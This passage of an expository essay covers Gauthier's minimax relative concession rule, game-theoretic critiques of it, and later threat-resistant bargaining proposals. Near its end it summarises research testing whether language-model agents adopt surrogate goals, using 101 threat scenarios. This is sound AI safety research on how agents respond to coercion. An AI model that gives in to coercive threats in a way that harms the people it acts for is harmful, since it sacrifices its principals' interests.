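In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier drew on Zeuthen's principle that the party less willing to risk a breakdown should make the next concession. Harsanyi had used the same principle to defend Nash's solution. Suppose Rosa proposes 61.8 for each of them, and Sam proposes 57.7 for her and 66.7 for himself. The two versions of the principle give opposite advice about who should give way:

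| Measured from | What Rosa would concede by accepting Sam's proposal | What Sam would concede by accepting Rosa's proposal | Who should give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current proposals (Harsanyi) | 6.6% | 7.3% | Rosa |
| Opening claims (Gauthier) | 42.3% | 38.2% | Sam |

The dispute is therefore about whether the opening claims should still count after both parties have given them up. Gauthier has to show that they should, but Binmore sees no reason why they would affect rational players. Rosa and Sam already know what each could claim, so they learn nothing from the announcements. Binmore thinks the concession stage is essentially Nash's demand game, in which the claims make no difference.

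Binmore also objects that Gauthier uses the word "concession" in two senses. Gauthier argued that each person seeks to minimize his concession, so nobody can expect another rational person to make a concession that he would not be willing to make himself. In the first half of this argument, a concession is a number given by the formula, and anyone who wants more utility will want this number to be small. In the second half, it is an act in particular circumstances. Rosa may expect Sam to do what she would do in the same circumstances, but two people who give up the same fraction may be in quite different circumstances. At 61.8 each, Rosa could raise Sam's payoff by 1.24 units by giving up one unit of her own. Sam would have to give up 1.24 units to raise hers by one, so he might reasonably deny that they are being asked for the same thing.

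Binmore accepts that Gauthier might be able to defend a more suitable definition of "concession", but finds no defence of this one. Uzan-Milofsky reports an objection from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who suspects that Gauthier's solution may only be the most salient one. Equal percentages are an obvious place to stop, but what stands out depends on people's psychology, so another division might stand out to someone else.

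The formula also has no term for how urgently each party needs an agreement. If Weak will run out of food in a week and Strong can wait for a year, their relative concessions are the same as if both could wait. In Rubinstein's model, the less patient party gets less. Gauthier eventually gave up his rule after seeing what such models implied.

### Three parties or more

With three or more parties, equal relative concessions may be impossible or very wasteful, and Gauthier did not require them. In an example adapted from Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, A and B divide up to 100, and C receives as much as the two of them together. Each starts from 0 and could get 100. All three can get the same fraction only if they get nothing, because if A and B received equal positive amounts, C would receive twice as much as either. Gauthier's rule gives A and B 50 each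 and C 100, so A and B each concede 50% and C concedes nothing.

Roth then enlarges the set of options so that the three can divide 200 as they like, as long as nobody gets more than 100. All the old outcomes are still available, and each party's maximum is still 100. But their positions are now symmetrical, so any symmetrical, Pareto-optimal rule gives each of them 66.7. C has lost 33.3 because new options appeared, which violates monotonicity. Roth uses this example to prove that no rule for three or more parties can satisfy Pareto-optimality, symmetry and monotonicity together. Gauthier therefore cannot claim monotonicity as an advantage over Nash when the bargain is among all the members of a society.

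The rule may also fail to select a single outcome. Suppose A, B, C and D all have to sign one agreement. A and B will divide 100 between them, while C and D will divide 150, but no individual can use more than 100. All four start from 0 and claim 100. A and B have to concede 50% each, so the largest concession cannot be smaller than that. It stays at 50% whether C and D take 75 each or one takes 100 and the other 50, so the rule does not determine which division they should choose.

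In *Gauthier's Approach to Distributive Justice and Other Bargaining Solutions* (1991), Gaertner and Klemisch-Ahlert showed that the general case needs a lexicographic version of the rule. The parties first make the largest concession as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. C and D then get 75 each. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier agreed that this solved the formal problem and that his own rule needed at least some modification. He complained that the new version, like the old one, ignores how people interacted to produce what they are dividing.

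Both versions also leave out anyone who is not a party to the bargain. Buchanan pointed out that two firms can cooperate in ways that harm their customers. Gauthier replied that the cooperation still has value for the firms, and that its disvalue for other people "need not be worrying". This reply is hard to accept in a theory of morals, although the proviso might give the customers some protection.

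### Abel, Mabel and Gable

In *Can We Agree on Morals?*, Hampton (1988) tests the rule on two investors. Mabel has $600 and Abel has $400. If they invest separately, Mabel earns $30 and Abel earns $20. A better fund, which accepts only investments of at least $700, would pay them $100 on their combined $1,000, so their cooperative surplus is $50.

Gauthier's rule splits the surplus equally, which gives Mabel $55 and Abel $45. Mabel could argue that returns should be proportional to investment, which would give her $60 and Abel $40. The philosopher David Copp suggested a defence of Gauthier's split to Hampton. If we set aside the first $400 from each, Mabel's extra $200 earns $20 in the fund but would have earned only $10 without Abel, so it seems fair for them to share the other $10. Hampton answers that Mabel could not have earned this money without her first $400 either. Hampton sees no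 reason why Abel's $400 should entitle him to part of the return on the extra $200 if Mabel's first $400 counts for nothing.

Hampton also describes a rule that credits Mabel with two-thirds of the surplus and gives her $63.33. This rule is less convincing, because Mabel provides only three-fifths of the money, and three-fifths of the surplus would bring her to $60, as the proportional rule does. Still, two plausible rules are enough for Hampton's point. She suspects that talk of contracts disguises an appeal to intuitions about fairness, and that people with different intuitions would imagine bargainers who prefer a different rule.

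Gauthier replied in *Moral Artifice* that he defends his rule by analysing rational bargaining, not by appealing to moral intuitions. This is the right kind of answer for him, but it makes the rule depend on the argument from equal rationality. The rule's history also gives some support to Hampton's suspicion. Uzan-Milofsky finds that in most of his writings up to 1979, Gauthier started from maximin relative benefit as a moral principle and then tried to reconcile it with rationality. In 1986 he presented the argument in the opposite order.

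Hampton's other objection is that Mabel may have more than one possible partner. Suppose Gable also has $400, and a second fund has the same minimum of $700. Abel and Gable can't pool their money. If Mabel invests $300 with each of them, each fund pays $70. Investing the same money alone, Mabel would have earned $15 and her partner $20, so the surplus in each fund is $35. Mabel gets half of the surplus, so she earns $32.50 per fund, or $65 in total. This is $10 more than she would earn by investing everything with Abel, because Gauthier's rule favours the smaller investor and she is now the smaller investor in both partnerships.

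Hampton concludes that large investors could use this option to insist on a proportional rule from the beginning. More generally, what it is rational for people to accept depends on what they could get in other groups as well as on what they could get alone. Gauthier's formula includes only what they could get alone. He had restricted the social contract to people who can join just one society, but Hampton points out that even within one society people can choose among many partners.

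Gauthier admitted that it is difficult to decide which groups should bargain over what when many people are involved. He thought, as Uzan-Milofsky recounts, that community ties usually develop naturally and that applying the rule in several stages would solve the problem. He did not show how the stages would work for Mabel. If she bargains with Abel first, she gets $55, but she has a reason to refuse that bargain while Gable is available.

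### Could anyone apply it?

Hardin argues that Gauthier's theory of justice depends largely on whether this rule is "workable and compelling", and he doubts that it would work in a real economy. The formula leaves out the costs of cooperation, such as the cost of organizing it. As a society grows, it becomes harder to tell what each person has contributed, how large the surplus is, and what share of it any contribution justifies. Very few people could noticeably reduce the surplus by withdrawing, so most have little power to hold out for better terms.

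The claims are difficult to calculate even in principle. David Braybrooke objected that people would have to identify the social arrangements under which they would do best, and that neither they nor a government could collect the necessary information. A surgeon's claim, for example, would depend on how well she could live in a society designed to benefit her as much as possible while everyone else got no more than their starting points. If she overstated the figure, her measured concession would be larger at every outcome, and the rule would award her more. Gauthier avoids this by assuming that the parties know one another's true utilities. Braybrooke (1982), in *Inequalities Not Conceded Yet*, also rejects the assumption that any principle of division is uniquely attractive.

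Gauthier can reply that the bargain is hypothetical, and that we only have to judge existing institutions as if they had resulted from one. But we would still need to know roughly what people could have claimed and what they would have had without cooperation. We can work this out in a few lines for two investors and a fund, but for a tax system, economists would have to estimate how each of millions of people would live under arrangements that nobody has tried.

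## Why did Gauthier give up minimax relative concession, and what did he put in its place?

Gauthier gave up minimax relative concession because of a model of two people bargaining. According to Uzan-Milofsky, most other objections hardly moved him. Game theorists persuaded him because they attacked the claim his argument depended on, that rational bargainers would arrive at this rule. Twenty years later he returned to much the same rule, but by then he had changed his view of rationality.

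### The retreat from 1988 to 1993

In *Moral Artifice* (1988), Gauthier still defended minimax relative concession as a result about rational bargaining, and wrote that an equal split reflects the parties' "equal bargaining power". In *Rational Constraint: Some Last Words* (1991), he admitted that the rule needed "at least some modification" for bargains among more than two people. The lexicographic version would have fixed this problem without changing the rule for two people.

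He went much further in *Uniting Separate Persons* (1993), where he accepted that what he had written about bargaining "is simply undercut by the non-cooperative approach". This approach models a negotiation move by move, including who speaks when and what each player loses by refusing, and works out what self-interested players would do at each point. Nash had supported his solution with both a model of this kind and axioms, and economists call the attempt to connect the two the Nash program. Gauthier had no such model for his rule. Binmore argued that there could never be one, because Gauthier's assumptions were too far from standard game theory. For example, game theorists assume that nobody chooses an option that is worse for them whatever the others do, but a constrained maximizer sometimes does.

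According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier found much of this convincing when he heard Rubinstein speak at a conference. But he was not persuaded by Binmore's attack on constrained maximization, and he still had doubts about the independence of irrelevant alternatives and about whether game theorists were right to discard Zeuthen's principle.

### Rubinstein's model

Rubinstein published his result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Suppose Rosa and Sam have to divide a pie of size 1. Rosa proposes a split, and Sam accepts or refuses. If he refuses, they wait one round and he proposes a split, and they keep taking turns until one of them accepts. Each round of waiting multiplies the value of whatever they get by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, half the pie in the next round is worth 0.45 of a pie now.

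Rubinstein required each player's strategy to be a best reply at every point in the negotiation, including points the players never reach. This rules out bluffing. Rosa may announce that she will refuse anything below 0.9, but if Sam then offers her 0.8, she does better by accepting, so he can ignore the announcement. In Nash's threat game, by contrast, the parties have to carry out their threats.

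Let x be the proposer's share in equilibrium. If Sam refuses Rosa's offer, he becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx to him now. He will therefore accept δx but nothing less. Rosa has no reason to offer more, so she keeps 1 − δx. She is the proposer, so this must also equal x:

x = 1 − δx

x = 1/(1 + δ)

Sam gets the remaining δ/(1 + δ), and they agree in the first round. If δ is 0.5, Rosa gets two-thirds of the pie. If it is 0.9, she gets 52.6%, and if it is 0.99, she gets 50.3%. As the time between offers shrinks toward zero, the discount factor approaches 1, so the advantage of going first disappears and each share approaches half.

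The result holds even without this derivation's assumption that every proposer gets the same share. Let M be the most that a proposer could get in any equilibrium, and m the least. A responder never holds out for more than δM, so m is at least 1 − δM, and never accepts less than δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. Both conditions can hold only if M and m both equal 1/(1 + δ). In Rubinstein's model, the loss from delay is enough to single out one equilibrium, whereas Nash's demand game had many until he added some uncertainty about which demands were compatible.

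### How haggling leads to Nash's solution

Nash's rule and Gauthier's both split a pie equally, but they differ in the earlier example where Rosa gets x and Sam gets at most 100 − x²/100. Gauthier's rule gives each of them 61.8, while Nash's gives Rosa 57.7 and Sam 66.7.

Suppose Rosa and Sam take turns making offers. Rosa offers Sam δ times what he would get by proposing in the next round, and Sam offers Rosa δ times what she would get by proposing in the next round. Compared with Rosa's proposal, Sam's multiplies her payoff by δ and divides his by δ, so the product of their payoffs is the same under both.

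| Discount factor | If Rosa proposes (Rosa, Sam) | If Sam proposes (Rosa, Sam) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60.7, 63.1 | 54.7, 70.1 |
| 0.99 | 58.0, 66.3 | 57.4, 67.0 |
| Approaching 1 | 57.7, 66.7 | 57.7, 66.7 |

Two different agreements with the same product lie on either side of the agreement with the largest product. As the time between offers shrinks, the two proposals move closer together, and they can meet only at the agreement with the largest product, which is Nash's solution.

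Rosa's claim to 100 plays no part in this. The regulation capping her payoff at 80 would change the outcome under Gauthier's rule, but it would not change any number in the table. To defend his rule, Gauthier would have needed a believable negotiation in which it matters that Rosa could have claimed 100, even though both know she will never get it.

### Patience as bargaining power

The parties may not be equally patient. If Rosa's discount factor is δ₁ and Sam's is δ₂, the same reasoning gives Rosa this share of the pie when she proposes first:

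(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If Sam loses value three times as fast as Rosa while they wait, her share of the surplus approaches three-quarters as the time between offers shrinks. In general, the parties divide the surplus in inverse proportion to how fast each loses value by waiting. A version of Nash's formula still describes the result, but it raises the more patient party's gain to a higher power before multiplying the two gains.

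This is awkward for the proviso. Suppose Strong and Weak bargain from 20 and 10, as Gauthier wanted, and Strong neither raids nor makes threats during the talks. Delay hurts Weak three times as much as it hurts Strong, perhaps because Weak can barely live on 10. Strong then gets three-quarters of the surplus of 70, which brings it to 72.5 and leaves Weak with 27.5. Strong got the same result earlier by threatening to destroy what Weak had. Weak's poverty reduces its payoff both by lowering its starting point and by making it more eager to settle.

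Gauthier could answer that the social contract is hypothetical, so nobody goes hungry while the parties talk. If we imagine them as equally patient, each gets half the surplus again. But equal patience is an assumption about bargaining power that does not follow from the parties being equally good at reasoning.

The model also casts doubt on Gauthier's starting point, because it measures the parties' gains against what they receive during the talks, raids included. If he accepted the model's account of how rational people divide a surplus, he would need a reason to reject its account of where they start.

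### Did he adopt Nash's solution?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* reports that Gauthier shifted to the Nash solution in 1993. Gauthier is more cautious in the passage Uzan-Milofsky quotes, where he wrote that defending his rule would require showing that, in the circumstances of the social contract, it "coincides with the Nash bargaining solution". He thus concedes that Nash's solution is the standard a bargaining rule has to meet, but leaves open whether his own rule might meet it.

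The two rules coincide if the parties can transfer utility one for one, as Strong and Weak can, or if the parties' positions are symmetrical. Neither condition is likely to hold in a real society, where people differ in their talents and cannot transfer utility in this way. One could make their positions symmetrical by having them bargain before they know who they will be, but that is close to Rawls's method, and the bargain would then add little.

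Uzan-Milofsky thinks that Gauthier's changes of mind in the 1990s pushed him towards Rawls. Gauthier stopped writing about bargainers who maximize utility and wrote instead about people deliberating over what kind of society to have. He also decided that he had been wrong to start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. He turned to the assurance game, in which each person does best by cooperating as long as the others do, so they mainly need to trust one another.

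Gauthier also changed his account of why people should keep agreements. Suppose your car breaks down in the desert and you promise a passing driver a large sum for a lift. It is in your interest to be someone who will pay, because otherwise the driver will leave you there. Once you are safe at home, paying only costs you money. Harman objected that a good reason to acquire a disposition may not be a good reason to act on it later. From 1988, Gauthier worked mostly with the philosopher Edward McClennen's idea of resolute choice, which holds that a person who has adopted a worthwhile plan has reason to carry it out even when another action looks better at the time.

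### Pareto-optimizing agents

Gauthier presented his revised theory in *Twenty-Five On* (2013), a retrospective on *Morals by Agreement*. The constrained maximizer in the earlier book was still a maximizer, who accepted limits because the agent benefited from doing so. Gauthier replaced the constrained maximizer with an agent whose reasons for action come from what everyone could achieve together on fair terms, provided the others do the same. He held that it cannot be rational for each member of a group to take less than each could get if they acted together.

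The companion paper, Gauthier's *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), compares two similar interactions in which people each seek their own best reply. The outcome is Pareto-optimal in only one of them, which fits Adam Smith's image of the invisible hand. For example, suppose two factories can each install a filter that costs its owner 3, saves the owner 4 and saves the neighbour 2. Each owner installs one out of self-interest, and each ends up 3 better off. If the filter instead costs 5 and saves each factory 4, an owner who installs one loses 1 whatever the neighbour does, so neither installs it, even though each would be 3 better off if both did.

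Orthodox game theorists consider having no filters the rational outcome in the second case, and would recommend changing the incentives, perhaps with a fine. Gauthier argued that having two filters is the rational outcome, because rationality in interaction depends on optimality, not best replies. A social contract specifies which optimal outcome people should aim for when the invisible hand fails.

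A sceptical factory owner could accept that two filters are better than none and still point out that she would gain 1 more by leaving hers out while her neighbour installed one. Gauthier answers that she should not be looking for her best reply. This avoids the old puzzle of how a maximizer could rationally choose not to maximize. But it gives her no reason she would recognize as self-interested, and the project's original purpose was to give people like her a reason to be moral.

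### Was maximin proportionate gain a new rule?

Pareto-optimality alone doesn't settle how to divide the gains. It rules out leaving Strong and Weak with 30 and 2, because both could have more, but allows splits of 55 and 45, 64 and 36, or 99 and 1. Gauthier again needed a rule of division, and proposed maximin proportionate gain. This rule measures each person's gain as a proportion of the most that person could have gained from cooperation, and makes the smallest proportion as large as possible.

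Accounts of this change differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gauthier's 2013 view as a less formal approach that is closer to his original solution than to Nash's. The philosopher Michael Moehler (2016) treats maximin proportionate gain as the old principle under a new name. The definition supports Moehler, because the proportion is what Gauthier called relative benefit in 1986. Rosa and Sam would therefore still get 61.8 each. As defined here, the rule may still fail to select a single outcome when several parties bargain.

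In 1986, Gauthier tried to justify his rule by proving that rational bargainers who made claims and then concessions would reach the outcome it prescribed. His 2013 justification starts instead from people who already mean to treat one another as equals and who choose the rule so that their bargaining power will not affect the result. Rubinstein's theorem no longer directly threatens his argument, because it concerns players who seek their best replies.

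As a result, Gauthier loses the argument that singled out his rule. Nash's solution is also Pareto-optimal and treats people in symmetrical positions alike. Mabel, the larger investor, could still say that fair terms should reflect contributions. Gauthier's old reply, that he was only analysing rational bargaining, no longer works once a wish for fair terms is part of what makes an agent rational.

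Moehler agrees with Gauthier that orthodox rational choice theory cannot justify maximin proportionate gain, but he keeps the theory and changes the principle. In *Contractarianism: Morality, Rationality, and the Context of Choice* (2023), he imagines people who want lasting peace above all and do not know whether they will be the stronger or the weaker side in future conflicts. They would want a rule that reflects bargaining power, because the strong might otherwise break it. They would also want to be sure of surviving, because people who cannot live on their share will go back to fighting. Moehler's principle therefore guarantees everyone a subsistence minimum, if there is enough for that, and applies Nash's rule above it.

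Moehler insists that bargaining must start from the minimum. If the minimum were only a limit on the result, the weakest people might stay at subsistence permanently while others took all the gains from peace. His argument assumes that people are roughly equal by nature, so each can expect to be the weaker party sometimes. Someone who expects always to be the stronger party has less reason to agree.

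### What survived

In *A Society of Individuals* (2016), Gauthier still relied on the idea that morality consists of terms rational people would agree to in advance.

Gauthier also kept the proviso. The revised theory still needs it, or something like it, because the new rule, like the old one, carries any unfairness in the starting point into the agreement. The proviso therefore protects Weak as much as it did under the old rule.

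The problem is worse for narrow compliance, because people who insist on nearly fair terms need to know roughly what is fair. If Rosa insists on the 61.8 she gets under Gauthier's rule and Sam insists on the 66.7 he gets under Nash's, they will not agree. The harm here is limited because each rule gives the disappointed party about 93% of what the other rule would. If both count that as nearly fair, they can cooperate under either rule. Disputes about the starting point are harder to tolerate, because Weak's 36 is only 80% of 45.

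Another change probably weakened the proviso more. In 1991 Gauthier redefined morality as a constraint on pursuing one's aims, whatever those aims are, and Uzan-Milofsky observes that this in effect drops the assumption that people take no interest in one another's interests. Gauthier had used that assumption to explain why a good farmer does not violate the proviso by outdoing a jealous neighbour. If the neighbour's wish to be the better farmer now counts among his aims, Gauthier needs a different explanation.

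### Learning how to divide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf among those who model bargaining as a process that develops over time. He doubts that reason singles out one division. He thinks divisions are conventions that people learn from experience, as they learn which side of the road to drive on. A convention lasts because each person does best to follow it as long as others do, and a different one might have lasted equally well.

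A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose people in Strong's position deal repeatedly with people in Weak's. In each deal, Strong demands either 55 or 64, and Weak demands either 45 or 36. If their demands add up to more than 100, Strong gets 30 and Weak gets 2. Each side expects the other to make each demand as often as it has in the past. Strong should then demand 64 if Weak has demanded 36 in more than 73.5% of past deals, and Weak should demand 45 if Strong has demanded 55 in more than 79% of them.

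Suppose that in ten earlier deals each side made its lower demand five times. Neither is confident enough to demand more, so for the next nine deals they ask for 55 and 36 and leave 9 units unclaimed. By then, each side has made its lower demand in 14 of 19 deals, or 73.7%. That is just enough for Strong to start asking for 64, but not enough for Weak to start asking for 45. Each later deal gives Strong more evidence that Weak will settle for 36, and the split of 64 and 36 becomes the convention. If Strong had asked for 55 in eight of the first ten deals, Weak would have demanded 45 from the eleventh deal on, and they would have settled on 55 and 45.

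So a small difference in early experience can decide which division lasts. Power still matters, because Strong risks less by demanding more. If a failed deal left Strong with 20 and Weak with 10 instead, Strong would need to be about 80% confident before demanding 64, while Weak would need to be about 74% confident before making its own higher demand. With the same even start, Weak would then raise its demand first, and the convention would be 55 for Strong and 45 for Weak.

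This is a plausible explanation of how people agree on a division without knowing each other's utilities or following a proof about equal concessions. It also explains why two societies might have different ideas of a fair share. But it cannot by itself justify the division people have learned. If Weak has become used to 36 because of earlier raids, it may be rational for Weak to keep asking for 36 after the raids stop, since anyone who asks for more will usually get no deal. Gauthier could accept this as history and still object that Weak would never have agreed to those terms from a fair starting point.

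## Can a rational bargainer refuse to reward threats?

If threats did not work, Weak could ignore them and would have less to fear from a bargain. Gauthier thought that they could not work between rational people. In *Morals by Agreement* he set aside the threats in Nash's theory because the bargainers would never choose to carry them out, and people who would not carry out a threat cannot credibly make it. He concluded that the most effective threats "prove to be idle".

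### Idle or only unused?

Binmore answers that an action nobody takes can still affect what everyone does. Fear of a fine keeps a motorist within the speed limit, even though she never has to pay one. In game theory, players likewise keep to an equilibrium because of what would happen if they deviated, though they never do. Rational bargainers in Nash's theory always agree, so they never carry out their threats, but what they agree on depends on those threats.

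Binmore is right about this, but his own doubts about commitment support the other half of Gauthier's argument. He won't accept a threat without a reason why the party would carry it out when the time came. If talks fail, Strong does better by raiding than by destroying what Weak has. So unless something forces Strong to carry out the threat of destruction, Weak can ignore it, and Strong's share falls from 72.5 to 64.

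Strong's payoff falls no further, because Strong would raid anyway. The credibility argument rules out the threat point but not Buchanan's starting point, so Gauthier still needs the proviso to reduce Strong's payoff to 55.

The argument also fits badly with the rest of his theory. His constrained maximizers benefit from being disposed to keep agreements, but a party can also benefit from being disposed to carry out threats. If Strong can bind itself to hand over Weak's 45 after the harvest, it seems able to bind itself to burn Weak's fields if the talks fail.

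Gauthier could say that others welcome a disposition to keep agreements because they gain from it, while they have every reason to avoid or resist a person who carries out threats. This is plausible, but it makes the case against threats depend on how the victims respond, so he would have to show that it is rational for Weak to resist.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) thinks it is reasonable to assume that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. But refusing also requires commitment. If Strong has really committed to destroy, Weak gets 27.5 by giving in and −20 by holding out.

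### How people bind themselves

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described how people commit themselves in practice. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Claiming that $16,000 is his limit won't help if the seller knows better, so he makes it true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

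The seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer, because the third party wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The buyer could guard against this by making the same bet with so many people that buying them all off would be too much trouble.

Schelling's more realistic examples work in a similar way. Union leaders who have persuaded their members that the company can pay $2 may lose their posts if they settle for $1.60. A government can send negotiators whose terms are fixed by a law that the legislature has no time to change. An insurance company can make a more convincing threat to go to court than a driver can, because backing down would hurt its reputation in later cases. In each example, something outside the negotiation makes it hard to back down, which is the kind of enforcement Binmore asks for.

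Wealth, strength and intelligence often do not help make a threat credible. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Threats also fail against people who cannot understand them or cannot deliver what the threatener wants. Weak could therefore hand its stores to an agent with no authority to give them to Strong. The same devices can make a refusal credible as well as a threat.

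### Refusing some of the time

The trouble with narrow compliance was how much a bargainer lost by refusing outright. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggests a way to refuse that loses less.

Yudkowsky imagines two computer programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over four rounds, they get 12 each by always cooperating or 8 each by always defecting. Suppose one program will cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided the other cooperates throughout. The other would then get 9 and the first 14. Although 9 is better than 8, Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should refuse, because otherwise every program that reads its code will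 offer it the same deal.

But the other program might honestly believe that the fair division is 11 for its opponent and 13 for itself. If each insists on its own idea of fairness, both end up with 8. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than a fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. An agent that considers 12 each fair should refuse 11 and 13 but may accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other program. The other program would have done better by agreeing to 12 each, so it gains nothing from its self-serving idea of fairness. It can accept 10 and 11 under the same rule, because both shares are below what it considers fair.

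A responder facing a single take-it-or-leave-it offer can follow this rule by refusing unfair offers at random. In the example in *Ultimatum game*, two people divide $10 and the responder considers $5 fair. If the proposer offers $4, she accepts with a probability of 83%. The proposer then expects $4.98, slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer, and she expects $3.32.

Weak can do the same if it considers 55 for Strong and 45 for itself fair. It accepts Strong's demand with a probability just low enough to keep Strong's average payoff below 55.

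| Strong's demand | If Weak refuses | Weak's highest chance of accepting | What Weak then expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 30 and 2 | 74% | 27 |
| 90 | 30 and 2 | 42% | 5 |
| 72.5 | 25 and −20 | 63% | 10 |

Against a demand for 64, Weak loses an average of 9 by refusing at random, compared with 34 by refusing outright, and random refusal is enough to make a fair offer Strong's best choice. It works less well against the threat of destruction in the bottom row. If Strong makes that threat anyway, out of stubbornness or because it misjudges Weak, Strong still averages almost 55, while Weak averages 10 instead of 45. Weak could reduce Strong's payoff from the demand by refusing more often, but this would reduce Weak's payoff too.

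Yudkowsky calls the fair outcome "magical" and doesn't say which division is fair, only how an agent should act once it has picked one. Strong could use the same rule to defend 64, so the rule can't replace the proviso. Yudkowsky also warns that the calculation must include the other side's alternatives. Selling a customer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't penalize her if she can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

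Binmore's doubt about commitment also applies here. Once Strong has demanded 64, Weak does better by accepting than by following the rule. Programs that can read each other's code may be able to show that they will refuse anyway, but people would need something like Schelling's bets to do so.

### A division that ignores destruction

Another approach is to choose a rule of division under which threats make little difference. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022) starts from the CoCo value, a solution in which each side tries to maximize its own utility minus the other's. With two parties and transferable utility, this is Nash's threat game. Later that year, Diffractor proposed replacing the CoCo value with the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value.

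The idea is easiest to understand when only one party can act and the other can only pay. Suppose Strong decides whether to work with Weak, to raid, or to destroy. Before any payment, working together gives Strong 25 of the harvest and Weak 75. Raiding still gives them 30 and 2, and destroying gives them 25 and −20. Strong prefers to raid, so Weak pays it slightly more than 5 to work together instead. Strong ends up with about 30 and Weak with about 70. Nash's threat game would give Strong 72.5 and Weak 27.5.

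Diffractor objects to starting from the raid and splitting the surplus equally, which might seem more natural and gives Strong 64 and Weak 36, because the result can jump when Strong's preferences barely change. Suppose Strong could also tax Weak, leaving Weak with 20. If the tax gave Strong 29.99, Strong would still prefer to raid. If it gave Strong 30.01, Strong would prefer to tax, and splitting the surplus equally from there would give 55 and 45. A change of 0.02 in the yield of a tax that nobody collects would thus move 9 units from Strong to Weak. Under the ROSE value, the same change raises Strong's payoff by 0.01.

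When both parties can act, each takes the first move half of the time. The party that moves first chooses an action, then pays the other just enough to reply in the way that makes their total as large as possible. Let e₁ be the most the first party can get in this way:

e₁ = the highest value, over its own actions, of (the largest total possible after that action − the most the other could get for itself)

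Define e₂ in the same way for the other party, and let T be the largest total they can produce together. The first party's ROSE value is

T/2 + (e₁ − e₂)/2

This is Nash's formula for transferable utility with e₁ and e₂ in place of the disagreement payoffs. If Strong destroys 22 units of Weak's goods, the largest possible total and the most Weak could get for itself both fall by 22. The difference between these two amounts stays the same, so the destruction doesn't raise e₁, and if Strong loses anything by carrying it out, Strong ends up with less.

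This reasoning covers only destruction that happens whatever Weak does. If Strong could arrange to ruin Weak after every reply except surrender, Weak's best reply would be to surrender, and e₁ would rise. Diffractor admits that such conditional threats are still rewarded, though the reward depends on how much the threatener can take for itself, not on how much harm it can do. If both parties become very good at making these threats, the result approaches a coin toss over who gets everything they want. Diffractor later described a possible successor that avoids this problem but still needed a lot of work.

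The ROSE value also depends on who holds the goods. If Strong collected 75 of the joint harvest instead of 25, working together would be its favourite action and it would keep all 75. Diffractor has no argument that self-interested agents would arrive at this rule, so Strong could ask why it should accept 30 when it could get more by threatening.

### Pointing the threat elsewhere

Surrogate goals leave the threat in place but make it harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless the agent withdraws from the local market. Before this happens, Bob can give his agent the extra goal of caring as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending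 it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

Alice has no reason to object to this, and Bob doesn't need to know how strong either side's position is. But it does not stop threats from benefiting whoever makes them. If Weak's agent had a surrogate goal, Strong would still get 72.5 from an agreement. Weak would benefit only if the talks failed, because its goods would then survive.

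Bob's agent must treat the two threats alike, and Alice must believe that it will. She would then be indifferent between them, so she might still choose the harmful one. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to harmful threats, but he would regret this if Alice had never noticed the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours. In the burning version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. They ran each scenario 20 times and compared how often the model gave in to the burning threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

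The researchers tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired responses. The third used three separate prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The fourth was the same, except that the researchers trained a model specially for the rewriting.

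Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, the model could stop money from burning, but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the model's behaviour in these scenarios by at most about 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed it by more than 10% when the model answered without reasoning first. The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on general tests of ability.

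The researchers needed elaborate prompts to get a sensible baseline. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones.

These results show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike when each threat has an obvious counterpart and the only choice is whether to give in. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now old models. Nobody played Alice, so the experiments did not test whether a real threatener would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and switch to the harmless threat.

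### What threats cost both sides

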